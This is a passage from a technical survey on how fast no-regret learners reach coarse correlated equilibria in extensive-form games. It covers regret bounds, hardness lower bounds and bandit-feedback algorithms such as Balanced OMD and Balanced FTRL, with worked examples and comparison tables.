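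The 2022 method that introduced lifting achieves regret of order $\log T$ in general convex games, where each player's strategies form a convex set and payoffs are linear in the player's own strategy. Sequence-form strategies on a tree meet these conditions, so the method applies without kernelisation. *Cautious Optimism* (2025) gets the same dependence on $T$ by lowering the learning rate of a player whose regret has become very negative. Such a player is already outperforming every fixed plan, so it can safely learn slowly, which makes the game more predictable for the other players.

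Several papers in 2026 removed the dependence on $T$. Liu and colleagues bound each player's regret by order $n^{21}\log^4P$, and *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (2026) achieves $n^3\log^2P$. Both methods forecast from many past rounds, and the forecast becomes more elaborate as the number of players grows. Repeatedly taking differences between rounds can amplify oscillations by a factor of $2^n$, but Liu and colleagues keep the amplification below $e$ by smoothing the payoffs with moving averages beforehand. In *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, Soleymani and Piliouras need only the last round's payoffs and bound regret by $96\sqrt n\,(2+\ln P)$. Their rule is a form of regret matching, and it is unclear whether it can run on a tree without listing the plans.

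For trees, the best current NFCCE rate comes from Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*. They keep the optimistic update but adjust the learning rate after each round:

$$\eta_i^{t+1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\beta^2+(\hat R_i^t/\Lambda)^2}},\qquad \beta=128\sqrt n,\qquad \Lambda=16(1+\ln P).$$

$\hat R_i^t$ is a "soft" regret, which compares the player's payoff with the best payoff of any fixed mixture of plans, minus a penalty for the mixture's distance from uniform. If the formula used ordinary regret, regret could grow in proportion to $T$, because Hedge always gives bad plans a little probability. The resulting losses would raise the regret, which would lower the learning rate and keep the bad plans in use. Soft regret avoids this loop. Computing the penalty term takes only the sum of all plan weights, which the recursion for $W$ already computes, so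 the rule runs efficiently on a tree.

Each player's regret is then at most $5120\sqrt n\,\ln P$ for every $T$, so the record is an NFCCE up to an error of $5120\sqrt n\,\ln P/T$. The constant is so large that this guarantee improves on the one for ordinary multiplicative weights, $2\sqrt{(\ln P)/T}$, only for errors below $1/(1280\sqrt n)$. With two players, that is about 0.0006 of the payoff range, whatever the size of the tree. For the thirty-sided die and an error of 0.1, the new bound requires 1.5 million rounds and the old one 8,300. Actual play may converge much faster than either bound guarantees.

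*A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) and *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) show that, with a constant learning rate, the plain optimistic rule keeps regret within order $\sqrt n\,\ln P\,\log T$ and below some constant that depends on the game. But Dagan and co-authors proved that with at least three players, this constant can be as large as $2^{\Omega(nP)}$, which is doubly exponential in the size of a tree. Where the logarithmic bound applies, regret can reach that size only once $\log T$ is itself exponential in $nP$. The lower bound therefore matters more for the theory of constant regret than for any game people could play.

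### Rates for the extensive-form notion

For EFCCE, the player plays fixed points of the transformations that the learner chooses, so making that learner optimistic is not enough. The payoffs stay predictable only if the fixed points also change slowly when the transformations do.

The fixed-point formula for EFCCE divides by $d_I$, the total weight of the triggers at or above $I$, which can be tiny. Suppose a player is certain to reach $I$, and two triggers there have weight 0.001 each, one of which proposes Left and the other Right. The player randomises evenly. If the weight of the trigger that proposes Left rises to 0.002, the player goes Left two thirds of the time, although the weight has changed by only 0.001. A learner whose weights change by a small percentage in each round avoids this problem. The formula only adds, multiplies and divides positive numbers, so small percentage changes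 in its inputs lead to small percentage changes in the strategy.

*Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* carries out such an argument and proves an error of order $T^{-3/4}$ for EFCE, and therefore for EFCCE, with factors polynomial in the size of the game. Extending earlier techniques directly to EFCE would have given an exponential factor. The closed formula makes the EFCCE case much easier.

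In 2023, Anagnostides, Farina and Sandholm reduced trigger regret to order $\log T$, again with polynomial factors. Pollatos and Marchesi give an explicit bound of order $n^2M^4\log T$ for all linear deviations, where $M$ is the largest number of sequences after which a player has no further move. Coarse trigger deviations are linear, so the bound covers EFCCE, but it is far from practical. For the thirty-sided die with two players, $M=60$ and $n^2M^4$ is about 52 million. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound would improve on that of the 2021 EFCCE algorithm only after about $10^{14}$ rounds.

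The table leaves out constants. $P$ is the largest number of plans any player has, so $\ln P$ is at most the number of information sets times $\ln A_i$.

| Equilibrium | Method | Error after $T$ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| NFCCE | CFR | $X_i\sqrt{A_i/T}$ |
| NFCCE | Kernelised multiplicative weights | $\sqrt{(\ln P)/T}$ |
| NFCCE | The same with optimism (2022) | $n\ln P\,\log^4T/T$ |
| NFCCE | Ha and Luo (2026) | $\sqrt n\,\ln P/T$ |
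| EFCCE | Trigger learners (2021) | $\lvert\Sigma_i\rvert/\sqrt T$ |
| EFCCE | Optimistic trigger learners (2022) | polynomial factor $\times\ T^{-3/4}$ |
| EFCCE | Anagnostides, Farina and Sandholm (2023) | polynomial factor $\times\ (\log T)/T$ |
| EFCCE | Pollatos and Marchesi (2026) | $n^2M^4(\log T)/T$ |

Known algorithms for normal-form games keep regret constant in $T$ against even stronger deviations. But their regret bounds are polynomial in the number of strategies, which makes them exponential in the size of the game tree for extensive-form games.

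### Mixtures of few product distributions

All the NFCCE bounds above grow with $\ln P$, which can be proportional to the number of information sets. In a one-shot game with $m$ actions, $\ln m$ is tiny compared with the size of the table. Could a better learning algorithm on a tree also need only logarithmically many rounds in the tree's size, at least for a moderate fixed error?

When learners randomise independently in each round, their overall play after $T$ rounds is an average of $T$ product distributions. Anagnostides and colleagues call an equilibrium of this form $T$-sparse. A 1-sparse coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, which is hard to compute. If finding a $T$-sparse one is also hard, no efficient learners can reach an equilibrium in $T$ rounds. Foster, Golowich and Kakade used this idea earlier for Markov games, where players move between states with known payoffs.

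The proof uses the fact that a player who declines before play can still watch the game. Suppose the mediator has everyone repeat their strategies from a random past round. In a one-shot game, a player who declines never learns which round was drawn, but in a game tree with many moves, the player can identify it from the others' early moves. The others' remaining moves are then independent of one another, so correlation no longer prevents the player from gaining by declining.

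The construction starts from a two-player game with $m$ actions each in which an approximate Nash equilibrium is hard to find. On the new tree, the two players repeat this game $H$ times and see all past moves. A third player, the Kibitzer, joins them and in each repetition names one of the two players and an alternative action for that player. If the Kibitzer names player 1 and action $b$, the payoffs are:

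- player 1 gets $\bigl[u_1(a_1,a_2)-u_1(b,a_2)\bigr]/H$;
- the Kibitzer gets the negative of that amount;
- player 2 gets 0.

Without the Kibitzer, players could support many other equilibria by threatening to punish each other in later repetitions. Here a punishment that lowers player 1's payoff for every action lowers both terms of the difference, so it has no effect.

In a $T$-sparse $\varepsilon$-NFCCE of this tree, a player who declines can estimate which of the $T$ product distributions is in use by weighting each in proportion to the probability it assigned to the moves so far. If $H\ge(\ln T)/\varepsilon^2$, the resulting estimates of each opponent's next move are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth on average over the $H$ repetitions. For $T=1000$ rounds and $\varepsilon=0.1$, 691 repetitions are enough.

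Player 1 can then decline and play a best reply to the estimate, which does at least as well as any action the Kibitzer names, up to an estimation error of $2\varepsilon$. Player 1's equilibrium payoff is therefore at least $-3\varepsilon$, and so is player 2's. The three payoffs add up to zero, so the Kibitzer gets at most $6\varepsilon$. The Kibitzer can also decline and name whichever player has the most to gain from deviating against the estimated strategies. If that gain were above $9\varepsilon$ at every node, declining would earn the Kibitzer more than $7\varepsilon$. That would improve on its equilibrium payoff by more than $\varepsilon$, which contradicts the definition of an $\varepsilon$-NFCCE. So at some node the two estimated strategies form a $9\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, and a program can find it by checking every node.

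Since the tree has roughly $m^{3H}$ nodes, the argument works only while $H$ is small. Anagnostides and colleagues assume the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, which holds that the standard PPAD-complete problem takes nearly exponential time. Under this hypothesis, approximate Nash equilibria take about $m^{\log m}$ time, so $H$ can be close to $\log m$. The logarithm of the tree's size is then about $\log^2m$, while $\log T$ is about $\log m$, its square root. The result is that efficient learners need at least $2^{\log^{1/2-o(1)}|\mathcal T|}$ rounds on some three-player trees with $|\mathcal T|$ nodes, even for a constant error. (The term $o(1)$ tends to zero as the tree grows.)

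### The bound of Peng and Rubinstein

Peng and Rubinstein (2024), in *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*, strengthen this result and weaken its assumption. They assume only that

$$\text{PPAD}\not\subset\text{TIME}\bigl(n^{\text{polylog}(n)}\bigr),$$

where $n$ here stands for the size of the input. In words, some problems in PPAD have no quasipolynomial-time algorithm. Under this assumption, there is a constant $\varepsilon>0$ for which no polynomial-time learning dynamics can guarantee an $\varepsilon$-NFCCE of every three-player tree game within

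$$2^{\log_2^{1-o(1)}|\mathcal I|}$$

rounds, where $|\mathcal I|$ is the total number of information sets.

They repeat a harder game, a two-player Bayesian game in which each player privately learns a type and then acts once. Finding strategies from which no type can gain more than a constant by deviating is PPAD-hard even with two actions per type, whereas a quasipolynomial algorithm can find approximate Nash equilibria of any ordinary two-player game. The Kibitzer now names a type as well as a player and an action. Because the starting problem is harder, the tree can be larger, and $H$ can be any fixed power of the logarithm of the number of types. Most of $\log|\mathcal I|$ then comes from the repetitions, so the exponent rises from 1/2 to nearly 1.

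The bound exceeds every fixed power of $\log|\mathcal I|$, which rules out learning on trees in a polylogarithmic number of rounds. For a constant error, CFR needs a number of rounds polynomial in the number of information sets, and kernelised multiplicative weights needs order $|\mathcal I|\log A_i$ rounds, so both are consistent with the bound. Constant regret doesn't make the number of rounds polylogarithmic either, because it improves the dependence on the error from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$ but leaves the factor $\ln P$.

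Peng and Rubinstein's lower bound is smaller than any fixed positive power of $|\mathcal I|$, so an algorithm that needs only $\sqrt{|\mathcal I|}$ rounds, or even $|\mathcal I|^{0.01}$, remains possible. They describe their bound as nearly matching the upper one, but this is true only of the exponent of the logarithm.

The result also covers EFCCE, because an $\varepsilon$-EFCCE is also an $\varepsilon$-NFCCE once every player is given an artificial first move. It still holds if the players update in turn, use different algorithms or are coordinated by one program, since the record of play is still a mixture of $T$ product distributions. It would not hold if the players had unlimited computing power, because they could compute a Nash equilibrium and play it from the first round. The proof requires three players, and whether two-player general-sum trees are equally hard was still open when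 Anagnostides and colleagues wrote. Two-player zero-sum trees are easier, because an efficient algorithm finds their Nash equilibria directly.

### One-shot and Bayesian games

In a one-shot game with $m$ actions per player, multiplicative weights takes on the order of $\log m$ rounds to reach a constant error. This does not conflict with the hardness result, because a tree game written as a table has $P$ strategies per player, and $\log P$ is about as large as the tree. The lower bound of Anagnostides and colleagues also applies to multiplicative weights and its optimistic version, since kernelisation lets multiplicative weights run efficiently on trees. Under the same hypothesis, both need at least $2^{(\log\log m)^{1/2-o(1)}}$ rounds in some $m$-action games. This was the first lower bound for these rules to grow with the number of actions, though it is well below $\log m$.

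Bayesian games can be easy to learn despite their hidden information. A player with $K$ types and $A$ actions has $A^K$ plans, so multiplicative weights over plans needs order $K\log A/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Peng and Rubinstein run a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each type. The game fixes the chance of each type, and it doesn't change as players learn, so each copy solves an ordinary one-shot problem with $A$ actions, and order $\log A/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough for all the copies together. For the player who sees the die and then moves Left or Right, 278 rounds bring the error down to 0.1, however many sides the die has.

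These copies reach EFCCE as well as NFCCE. Each type has low regret individually, so a player who has learned its type would gain at most $\varepsilon$ by refusing the recommendation. By combining copies that restart at different intervals, Peng and Rubinstein also reach an approximate version of Aumann's correlated equilibrium in $(\log A/\varepsilon^2)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds, again regardless of the number of types.

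Separate copies lose this guarantee on a general tree, because the other players' moves also determine how often an information set comes up.

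## How many games must be played when the game is unknown

Each time a player plays the game with the thirty-sided die, they see one roll, make one move and get one payoff, without learning what any other move would have earned. Learning theorists call this bandit feedback. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* that players can still reach an NFCCE with only this feedback. The number of games they need grows with the number of information sets times the number of actions, and no algorithm can avoid that growth.

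In the model, every game lasts $H$ steps. At each step, player $i$ observes an information set, picks one of $A_i$ actions and receives a reward between 0 and 1, so a player's total reward per game is at most $H$. The players know neither the payoffs nor the chance probabilities, and they never see one another's information sets.

### Estimating moves the player did not make

CFR updates every information set after every round, but one game yields rewards at only $H$ of them. Importance weighting fills in the rest. Bai and colleagues work with losses, where the loss at a step is 1 minus the reward $r$. Let $q(I,a)$ be the probability that the player's own moves lead to $I$ and then include $a$, and let $p(I)$ be the probability that chance and the other players allow $I$. After each game, the estimated loss of action $a$ at $I$ is

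$$\hat\ell(I,a)=\begin{cases}(1-r)/q(I,a)&\text{if the player reached } I \text{ and played } a,\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The player reaches $I$ and plays $a$ with probability $p(I)\,q(I,a)$, so the estimate equals $p(I)(1-r)$ on average, the same value that full feedback would have given.

The estimate can vary widely around that average. Its mean square is $p(I)(1-r)^2/q(I,a)$, which is large when $q(I,a)$ is small. If the player's own moves lead to a particular action once in 1,000 games, the estimate is zero in at least 999 of them and can reach 1,000 in the other. Random exploration doesn't solve this by itself, since a player who makes ten two-way choices by coin flip follows any particular path only once in 1,024 games.

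### Exploring a lopsided tree

Bai and colleagues explore with balanced policies, one for each step $h$. Before step $h$, the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the number of information sets at step $h$ that can follow it. From step $h$ onwards, it chooses each available action with equal probability. An earlier version by Farina, Kroer and Sandholm balanced only the last step.

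In one three-step game, the player has two actions at every information set. The player first chooses Short or Long. Short leads to one information set, and each action there leads to a different information set at step 3. After Long, the player sees the roll of a fair three-sided die, acts, sees another roll and acts again. There are $1+3=4$ information sets at step 2 and $2+18=20$ at step 3, so the last step has 40 pairs of an information set and an action.

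| Policy | Chance of Short | Chance of Long | Chance of each last-step pair after Short | Chance of each last-step pair after Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice everywhere | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/72 |
| Balanced for step 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/16 | 1/48 |
| Balanced for step 3 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 1/40 | 1/40 |

The policy for step 3 visits all 40 pairs equally often. In a more lopsided tree, the difference can be far larger. Suppose five two-way choices create 32 paths, of which 31 end at a single information set each and the last leads to a 969-sided die. Choosing evenly at each step reaches the die in one game out of 32, while the policy for step 6 reaches it in 97% of games.

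Visits come out equal only because the die is fair. The proofs need a weaker property, which holds whatever chance and the other players do. Write $q^*_h$ for the balanced policy's own probabilities and $X_h$ for the number of information sets at step $h$. For every strategy $q$ of a player with $A$ actions,

$$\sum_{(I,a)\text{ at step }h}\frac{q(I,a)}{q^*_h(I,a)}=X_hA.$$

In the example, a player who always picks Long and has fixed actions afterwards can end at any of nine pairs, depending on the rolls. The balanced policy for step 3 gives each of these pairs a probability of $0.9\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=0.225$, so the sum is $9/0.225=40$. A player who picks Short ends at one pair, so the sum is $1/0.025=40$. If the denominator used even play instead, the sums would be 72 and 8.

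This identity limits the error of the estimates for all strategies at once. Suppose the player collects estimates for step $h$ over $T$ games while exploring with $q^*_h$. Freedman's inequality, a relative of Azuma's that takes variance into account, limits the error in the summed loss of $(I,a)$ to

$$\eta\sum_{t}p^t(I)+\frac{\iota}{\eta\,q^*_h(I,a)}$$

with high probability, for any fixed $\eta$ between 0 and 1 and a logarithmic factor $\iota$. To evaluate a strategy $q$, we multiply these errors by $q(I,a)$ and add them up over all pairs at the step. The first terms come to $\eta T$, because in every game the player ends up at exactly one pair. By the identity, the second terms come to $\iota X_hA/\eta$. Choosing $\eta=\sqrt{\iota X_hA/T}$ makes the total $2\sqrt{\iota X_hAT}$, or $2\sqrt{\iota X_hA/T}$ per game. With even exploration, $X_hA$ could become as large as $X_hA^h$.

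### Balanced CFR and Balanced OMD

In Balanced CFR, the players take turns exploring in each round. The explorer plays $H$ games while everyone else keeps their current strategy. In the $h$-th game, the explorer follows the balanced policy for step $h$ through step $h$, then returns to their current strategy. Dividing the losses from step $h$ onwards by $q^*_h(I,a)$ gives an unbiased estimate of the counterfactual loss at the visited pair $(I,a)$. The local learners then update by multiplicative weights, with a learning rate proportional to $q^*_h(I,a)$. Regret matching also works, but its bound contains $A_i^2$ instead of $A_i$.

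Losses from one step onwards can add up to $H$, so the error at step $h$ is of order $H\sqrt{X_hAT}$. Summed over the steps, this is at most $\sqrt{H^3XAT}$, where $X$ is the player's total number of information sets. Bai and colleagues prove a bound of this order for the strategies that the algorithm maintains. The strategies that the explorer actually plays can do much worse, so the bound is a poor guide to players' payoffs during learning. *Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game* (Pasteris, Savani and Turocy, 2026) raises this objection to sampled versions of CFR in general.

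Balanced OMD avoids the problem by playing its current strategy in every game. Online mirror descent (OMD) picks the next strategy by minimising the latest estimated losses plus a penalty for moving away from the current strategy. Balanced OMD makes two changes to this method to suit lopsided trees.

The estimate divides the loss by $q^t(I,a)+\gamma\,q^*_h(I,a)$ instead of $q^t(I,a)$, where $q^t$ is the current strategy and $\gamma$ is a small constant. This biases estimated losses slightly downwards but keeps them below $X_hA/\gamma$, even for moves that the player almost never makes.

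The penalty also divides the distance moved at each information set by $q^*_h(I,a)$. At the last step, the update multiplies the probability of the action just played by $e^{-\eta q^*_h(I,a)\hat\ell(I,a)}$ and then rescales. Suppose the player in the Short/Long game currently chooses evenly and suffers a loss of 1 at the last step. Ignoring $\gamma$, the estimated loss is 8 after either first move, because the player's own choices have probability 1/8. The exponent is $-0.2\eta$ after Short and $-1.8\eta$ after Long. A visit after Long therefore has nine times the effect on the exponent, which compensates for each pair there being visited one ninth as often.

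Each update affects only the information sets visited in that game, so it takes time proportional to $HA$. The player's actual regret is at most of order $\sqrt{H^3XAT}$, up to logarithmic factors, even if the opponents adapt to the player's past behaviour.

### The guarantee for NFCCE

When all players run Balanced OMD, the average of their joint strategies is an $\varepsilon$-NFCCE with high probability after

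$$T\approx\frac{H^3\,\max_i X_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

games, leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound contains a maximum and not a sum because all players learn from the same games. Balanced CFR needs as many rounds, but each round consists of $nH$ games, one set of $H$ for each explorer.

In earlier methods, the number of games grew faster with the size of the tree. In the comparison by Bai and colleagues, a mirror descent method by Farina, Schmucker and Sandholm needs on the order of $X^4A^3/\varepsilon^2$ games for a player with $X$ information sets. Kozuno, Ménard, Munos and Valko reduced this to $X^2A/\varepsilon^2$ in 2021 with IXOMD, which already biased its estimates downwards but did not balance its penalty. Balancing removes another factor of $X$, which is usually the largest number in the formula.

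### A lower bound from a single decision-maker

Suppose every player except player 1 has only one action at each information set. Then a distribution is an $\varepsilon$-NFCCE exactly when player 1's expected payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, so finding one means solving player 1's decision problem by trial and error.

Let player 1 see a fair $X_1$-sided die and then choose one of $A_1$ moves, each of which wins 1 or nothing. After each side, one unknown move wins with probability $\tfrac12+4\varepsilon$ and the others with probability $\tfrac12$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best payoff, player 1 must choose the better move at least three quarters of the time. Finding it after a given side takes on the order of $A_1/\varepsilon^2$ tries, because telling two such probabilities apart takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries of each move. Each side comes up only once in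 $X_1$ games, so player 1 needs on the order of

$$\frac{X_1A_1}{\varepsilon^2}$$

games in total. Giving the choices to whichever player has the largest $X_iA_i$ turns this into the maximum in the upper bound. With thirty sides, two moves and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 6,000 games, before constants. With full feedback, 278 rounds were enough.

Bai and colleagues get the same bound without chance moves. In their tree, player 1 makes $H$ choices in a row, and each of the $A^H$ possible paths has its own unknown probability of winning. The player may have to try nearly every path, and because the tree has fewer than $2A^{H-1}$ information sets, $XA$ is less than twice the number of paths. They state the bound for Nash equilibria of two-player zero-sum games, and Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, note that it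 extends directly to NFCCE.

The upper and lower bounds have the same dependence on $X_iA_i$ and $\varepsilon$ but differ by a factor of $H^3$. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022) close this gap in *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* by improving both bounds.

One factor of $H$ is provably unavoidable if the number of actions may vary between information sets. The proof uses a game in which the player chooses among $k$ actions at the first step, has only forced moves afterwards, and earns the same random reward $H$ times. The player has $kH$ actions in total. An error of $\varepsilon$ over the whole game is an error of $\varepsilon/H$ per step, so learning takes on the order of $k(H/\varepsilon)^2$ games, which is $H$ times $kH/\varepsilon^2$.

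Their algorithm Balanced FTRL matches this. FTRL ("follow the regularised leader") minimises the total estimated loss over all past games plus a penalty that keeps the strategy random. If a player has the same number of actions everywhere, a suitable choice of learning rates also removes the last factor of $H$. The theorems concern two-player zero-sum games, but the regret bound holds whatever the opponent does, so all the other players together can be treated as one opponent. Balanced OMD leads to an NFCCE in the same way.

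### Learning the tree along the way

Both balanced algorithms of Bai and colleagues require the number of information sets that can follow each action. The player must therefore know which of their own information sets can follow which of their moves, but not the payoffs, the chance probabilities or anything about the other players' trees. This is a mild requirement for a game with written rules, since a program can count the information sets in one pass over the tree. It is a real restriction for a bidder who doesn't know what offers may come up later in a negotiation.

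Neither IXOMD nor Adaptive FTRL, another algorithm by Fiegel and colleagues, needs this knowledge. Adaptive FTRL replaces the count with an estimate from play. Each time the player visits $I$ and plays $a$, the algorithm adds roughly $1/q^t(I,a)$ to a running total for that pair. On average, this total counts how often chance and the other players would have allowed the player to reach $I$. The algorithm lowers its learning rate at $I$ as the total grows, because a larger total means it has learned more about $I$. Its bound on the number of games is a factor of $H$ larger than Balanced FTRL's, and Fiegel and colleagues left open whether that factor is necessary.

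Suppose three players play a three-step game. Player 1 has 1,000 information sets with two actions each, player 2 has 200 with five, and player 3 has 50 with four. The products $X_iA_i$ are 2,000, 1,000 and 200, so player 1 determines the bound. The table shows the number of games needed, ignoring constants and logarithms, to find an NFCCE with an error of $\varepsilon=0.3$, which is 10% of the highest possible payoff.

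| Algorithm | Must know the tree | Games needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IXOMD | No | $H^2\max_i X_i^2A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 200 million |
| Balanced CFR | Yes | $nH^4\max_i X_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 5.4 million |
| Balanced OMD | Yes | $H^3\max_i X_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 600,000 |
| Adaptive FTRL | No | $H^2\max_i X_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 200,000 |
| Balanced FTRL | Yes | $H\max_i X_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 67,000 |

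The omitted constants and logarithms raise the bound substantially. With them included, the theorem of Fiegel and colleagues guarantees that Balanced FTRL reaches this accuracy with 99% probability only after about 27 million games. With full feedback, kernelised multiplicative weights needs at most 277,000 rounds for the same three players.

The ranking in the table is also a poor guide to speed in practice. Fiegel and colleagues tested IXOMD, Balanced OMD and their own two algorithms on two-player Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice, where each player has 12, 1,092 and 24,570 actions in total. After they tuned the learning rates separately for each algorithm and game, all four performed about equally well, with Adaptive FTRL slightly behind. With the learning rates from the theory, the algorithms did barely better than their worst-case bounds. All three games are zero-sum, so the tests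 measured distance from a Nash equilibrium and don't show how quickly several players reach an NFCCE.

### The extensive-form notion

Song and colleagues give the main result with bandit feedback for equilibria in which players can refuse recommendations during the game. They define a family of equilibria called $K$-EFCE, in which a player sees each of the mediator's recommendations before acting and may depart from it, but receives no more after the $K$-th departure. A larger $K$ allows more deviations, so fewer distributions qualify as equilibria.

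Their example of the difference uses a game with $K+1$ steps, in which two players choose 1 or 2 at the same time at every step and see all past choices. Player 1 gets 1/2 if the choices match at every step, 1 if they differ at every step, and nothing otherwise. Player 2 always gets nothing. The mediator flips a fair coin at each step and recommends the same number to both. Player 1 would earn 1 for certain by doing the opposite of every recommendation. But after $K$ departures player 1 has to guess at the last step and so expects only 1/2, the same as for obeying. So the distribution is a $K$-EFCE but not a $(K+1)$-EFCE.

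At $K=0$ the player sees no recommendations, which gives NFCCE. At $K=1$ the exact equilibria are those of EFCE. No value of $K$ gives EFCCE, because players in this family always look at a recommendation before departing from it. The two versions of the matching game show that EFCCE is stricter than NFCCE and looser than EFCE, and values of $K$ above 1 are stricter than EFCE.

Song and colleagues prove that players with bandit feedback can reach an $\varepsilon$-approximate $K$-EFCE in a number of games of order

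$$n\binom{H}{K}^{2}\,\frac{\max_i X_iA_i^{K+1}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for $K\le H$, up to logarithms and further powers of $H$. The factor $A_i^K$ reflects the number of recommendation histories to which a deviator could respond. Estimating losses from single games adds one more factor of $A_i$. The algorithm explores as Balanced CFR does, but it has to combine balanced and current moves in a different way for each set of steps at which a deviator might depart. In each round, the players therefore play $3nH\binom HK$ games. As with Balanced CFR, the bound applies to the strategies the algorithm maintains and not to those it plays while exploring.

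An $\varepsilon$-approximate 1-EFCE is also an $\varepsilon$-approximate EFCCE, because a deviator who sees the recommendation can ignore it, which makes every coarse trigger deviation available at $K=1$. The guarantee would be weaker under the usual definition of an approximate EFCE, in which each deviation responds to only one particular recommendation. A coarse deviation combines up to $A_i$ of these deviations, so its gain could be $A_i$ times as large.

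Players can therefore learn an EFCCE in on the order of $\max_i X_iA_i^2/\varepsilon^2$ games, times $n$ and a power of $H$. In the three-player example, player 2 has the largest value of $X_iA_i^2$, 5,000, with fewer information sets than player 1 but more actions. Multiplying the factors in the theorem gives about 365 million games, compared with 600,000 for an NFCCE with Balanced OMD. Each round takes 81 games.

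The lower bound of order $X_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ also applies to EFCCE, because the tree where player 1 makes $H$ choices in a row has only one first information set, so an $\varepsilon$-EFCCE is also an $\varepsilon$-NFCCE. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by one factor of $A_i$, besides $n$ and the powers of $H$. A learner designed for coarse trigger deviations might close part of this gap, since it considers one trigger per information set instead of one per action, but Song and colleagues did not analyse such a learner.

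With full feedback, their method reaches a 1-EFCE in on the order of $X_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, again up to powers of $H$. This also improves the bound for EFCCE, since the trigger algorithms of 2020 and 2021 had bounds of order $X_i^2A_i^2/\varepsilon^2$.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have mostly changed the goal or the feedback. In *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Maiti, Fan and colleagues (2025) study a learner who sees only the total payoff of each game. They represent each plan as a path through a graph with $E$ edges and achieve regret of order at most $\sqrt{E\,T\ln P}$, where $P$ is the number of plans. The bound holds with high probability against opponents who adapt to the learner's past moves, as other learners do, so self-play leads to an NFCCE. But $\ln P$ can be proportional to the number of information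 sets, so the guarantee is weaker than that of the balanced algorithms, which also use the reward at each step.

Pasteris and colleagues measure regret against a player who may switch strategies during the $T$ games. If the best such player uses $S$ strategies in turn and the learner knows $S$, the learner's expected regret is of order $\sqrt{S\,H\,X_iA_i\,T}$ up to logarithms. The algorithm is close to Balanced OMD, but after each game it also moves the probabilities at the visited information sets slightly towards an even mixture, so that no action's probability becomes too small to recover. The algorithm still needs to know the game tree. The theorem assumes that the opponents fixed all their moves in advance, which learning opponents do not do, so it gives no guarantee for NFCCE in self-play.

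*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) studies how close the players' current strategies, not just their averages, come to equilibrium. It extends its analysis to game trees, but only for two players with opposed interests.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* addresses general games with many players. A mediator who doesn't know the players' payoffs observes how each game went and wants to lead them to the EFCE that is best for the mediator. It sends recommendations and pays the players small rewards, and they respond with no-regret learning. After $T$ games, the mediator's payoff is within order $T^{-1/4}$ of its payoff in the best EFCE, and the average payment per game has fallen to order $T^{-1/8}$, so halving the payments takes 256 times as many games.

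Learning the payoffs takes the most games. The bound on the number of games needed is proportional to a quantity for which the paper gives only an upper limit, the product of the numbers of actions at every information set of every player. For the three players above, that product is $2^{1000}\cdot5^{200}\cdot4^{50}$. The balanced algorithms reach some equilibrium after a number of games proportional to $\max_i X_iA_i$, but no one can choose which equilibrium they reach.

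## What grows with the number of players

The bound on the number of games that Balanced OMD needs depends on the largest $X_iA_i$ among the players. The number of players, $n$, appears in the bound only inside a logarithm, although the number of joint plans grows exponentially with $n$. But $X_i$ can also grow exponentially with $n$, and the bound doesn't include some of the work of coordinating the players.

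### Five values instead of ten million

Ten players with five actions each have $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ joint action profiles. A learner who wanted to know its payoff from every profile would have to see each one at least once. To keep its external regret low, however, player $i$ needs only five averages,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(b,a_{-i}^t)\quad\text{for each of the five actions } b,$$

where $a_{-i}^t$ stands for the other nine players' actions in round $t$. Those nine actions matter only through their effect on the five numbers. Full feedback supplies all five in every round, and importance weighting estimates them from single rewards. With full feedback, the bound for multiplicative weights, $2\sqrt{T\ln5}$, brings the error down to 0.1 after 644 rounds, whether there are ten players or a hundred.

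The same averages are not enough for a Nash equilibrium, because they measure how each action did against the others' joint play, which may be correlated. In a Nash equilibrium, each strategy must be a best reply to opponents who play independently. Checking a proposed Nash equilibrium is easy, because the players can play it repeatedly while each estimates five values. Finding one is hard, because a change in one player's strategy changes the values for all the others. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) cites a lower bound showing that, in one-shot games, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium can take a number of payoff queries exponential in $n$, even if each player has two actions and every answer is exact.

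This bound does not apply to some games. In a potential game, the amount any player gains by changing strategy alone equals the change in a single function shared by all players, so players can improve one at a time without undoing one another's progress. For potential games with states, Song and colleagues find an approximate Nash equilibrium in a number of episodes that grows with the sum of the players' action counts instead of their product.

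### When players watch one another

Suppose $n$ players move in turn for two rounds, with two actions each, and everyone sees every move. Before the last player's first move, the others have made $n-1$ moves, which gives the last player $2^{n-1}$ information sets. Before the last player's second move, the players have made $2n-1$ moves in total, which gives another $2^{2n-1}$. If each player saw only their own moves, the last player would have three information sets regardless of the number of players.

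| Players | Last player's information sets, public moves | Last player's information sets, hidden moves | Leaves of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 3 | 64 |
| 6 | 2,080 | 3 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 524,800 | 3 | 1,048,576 |

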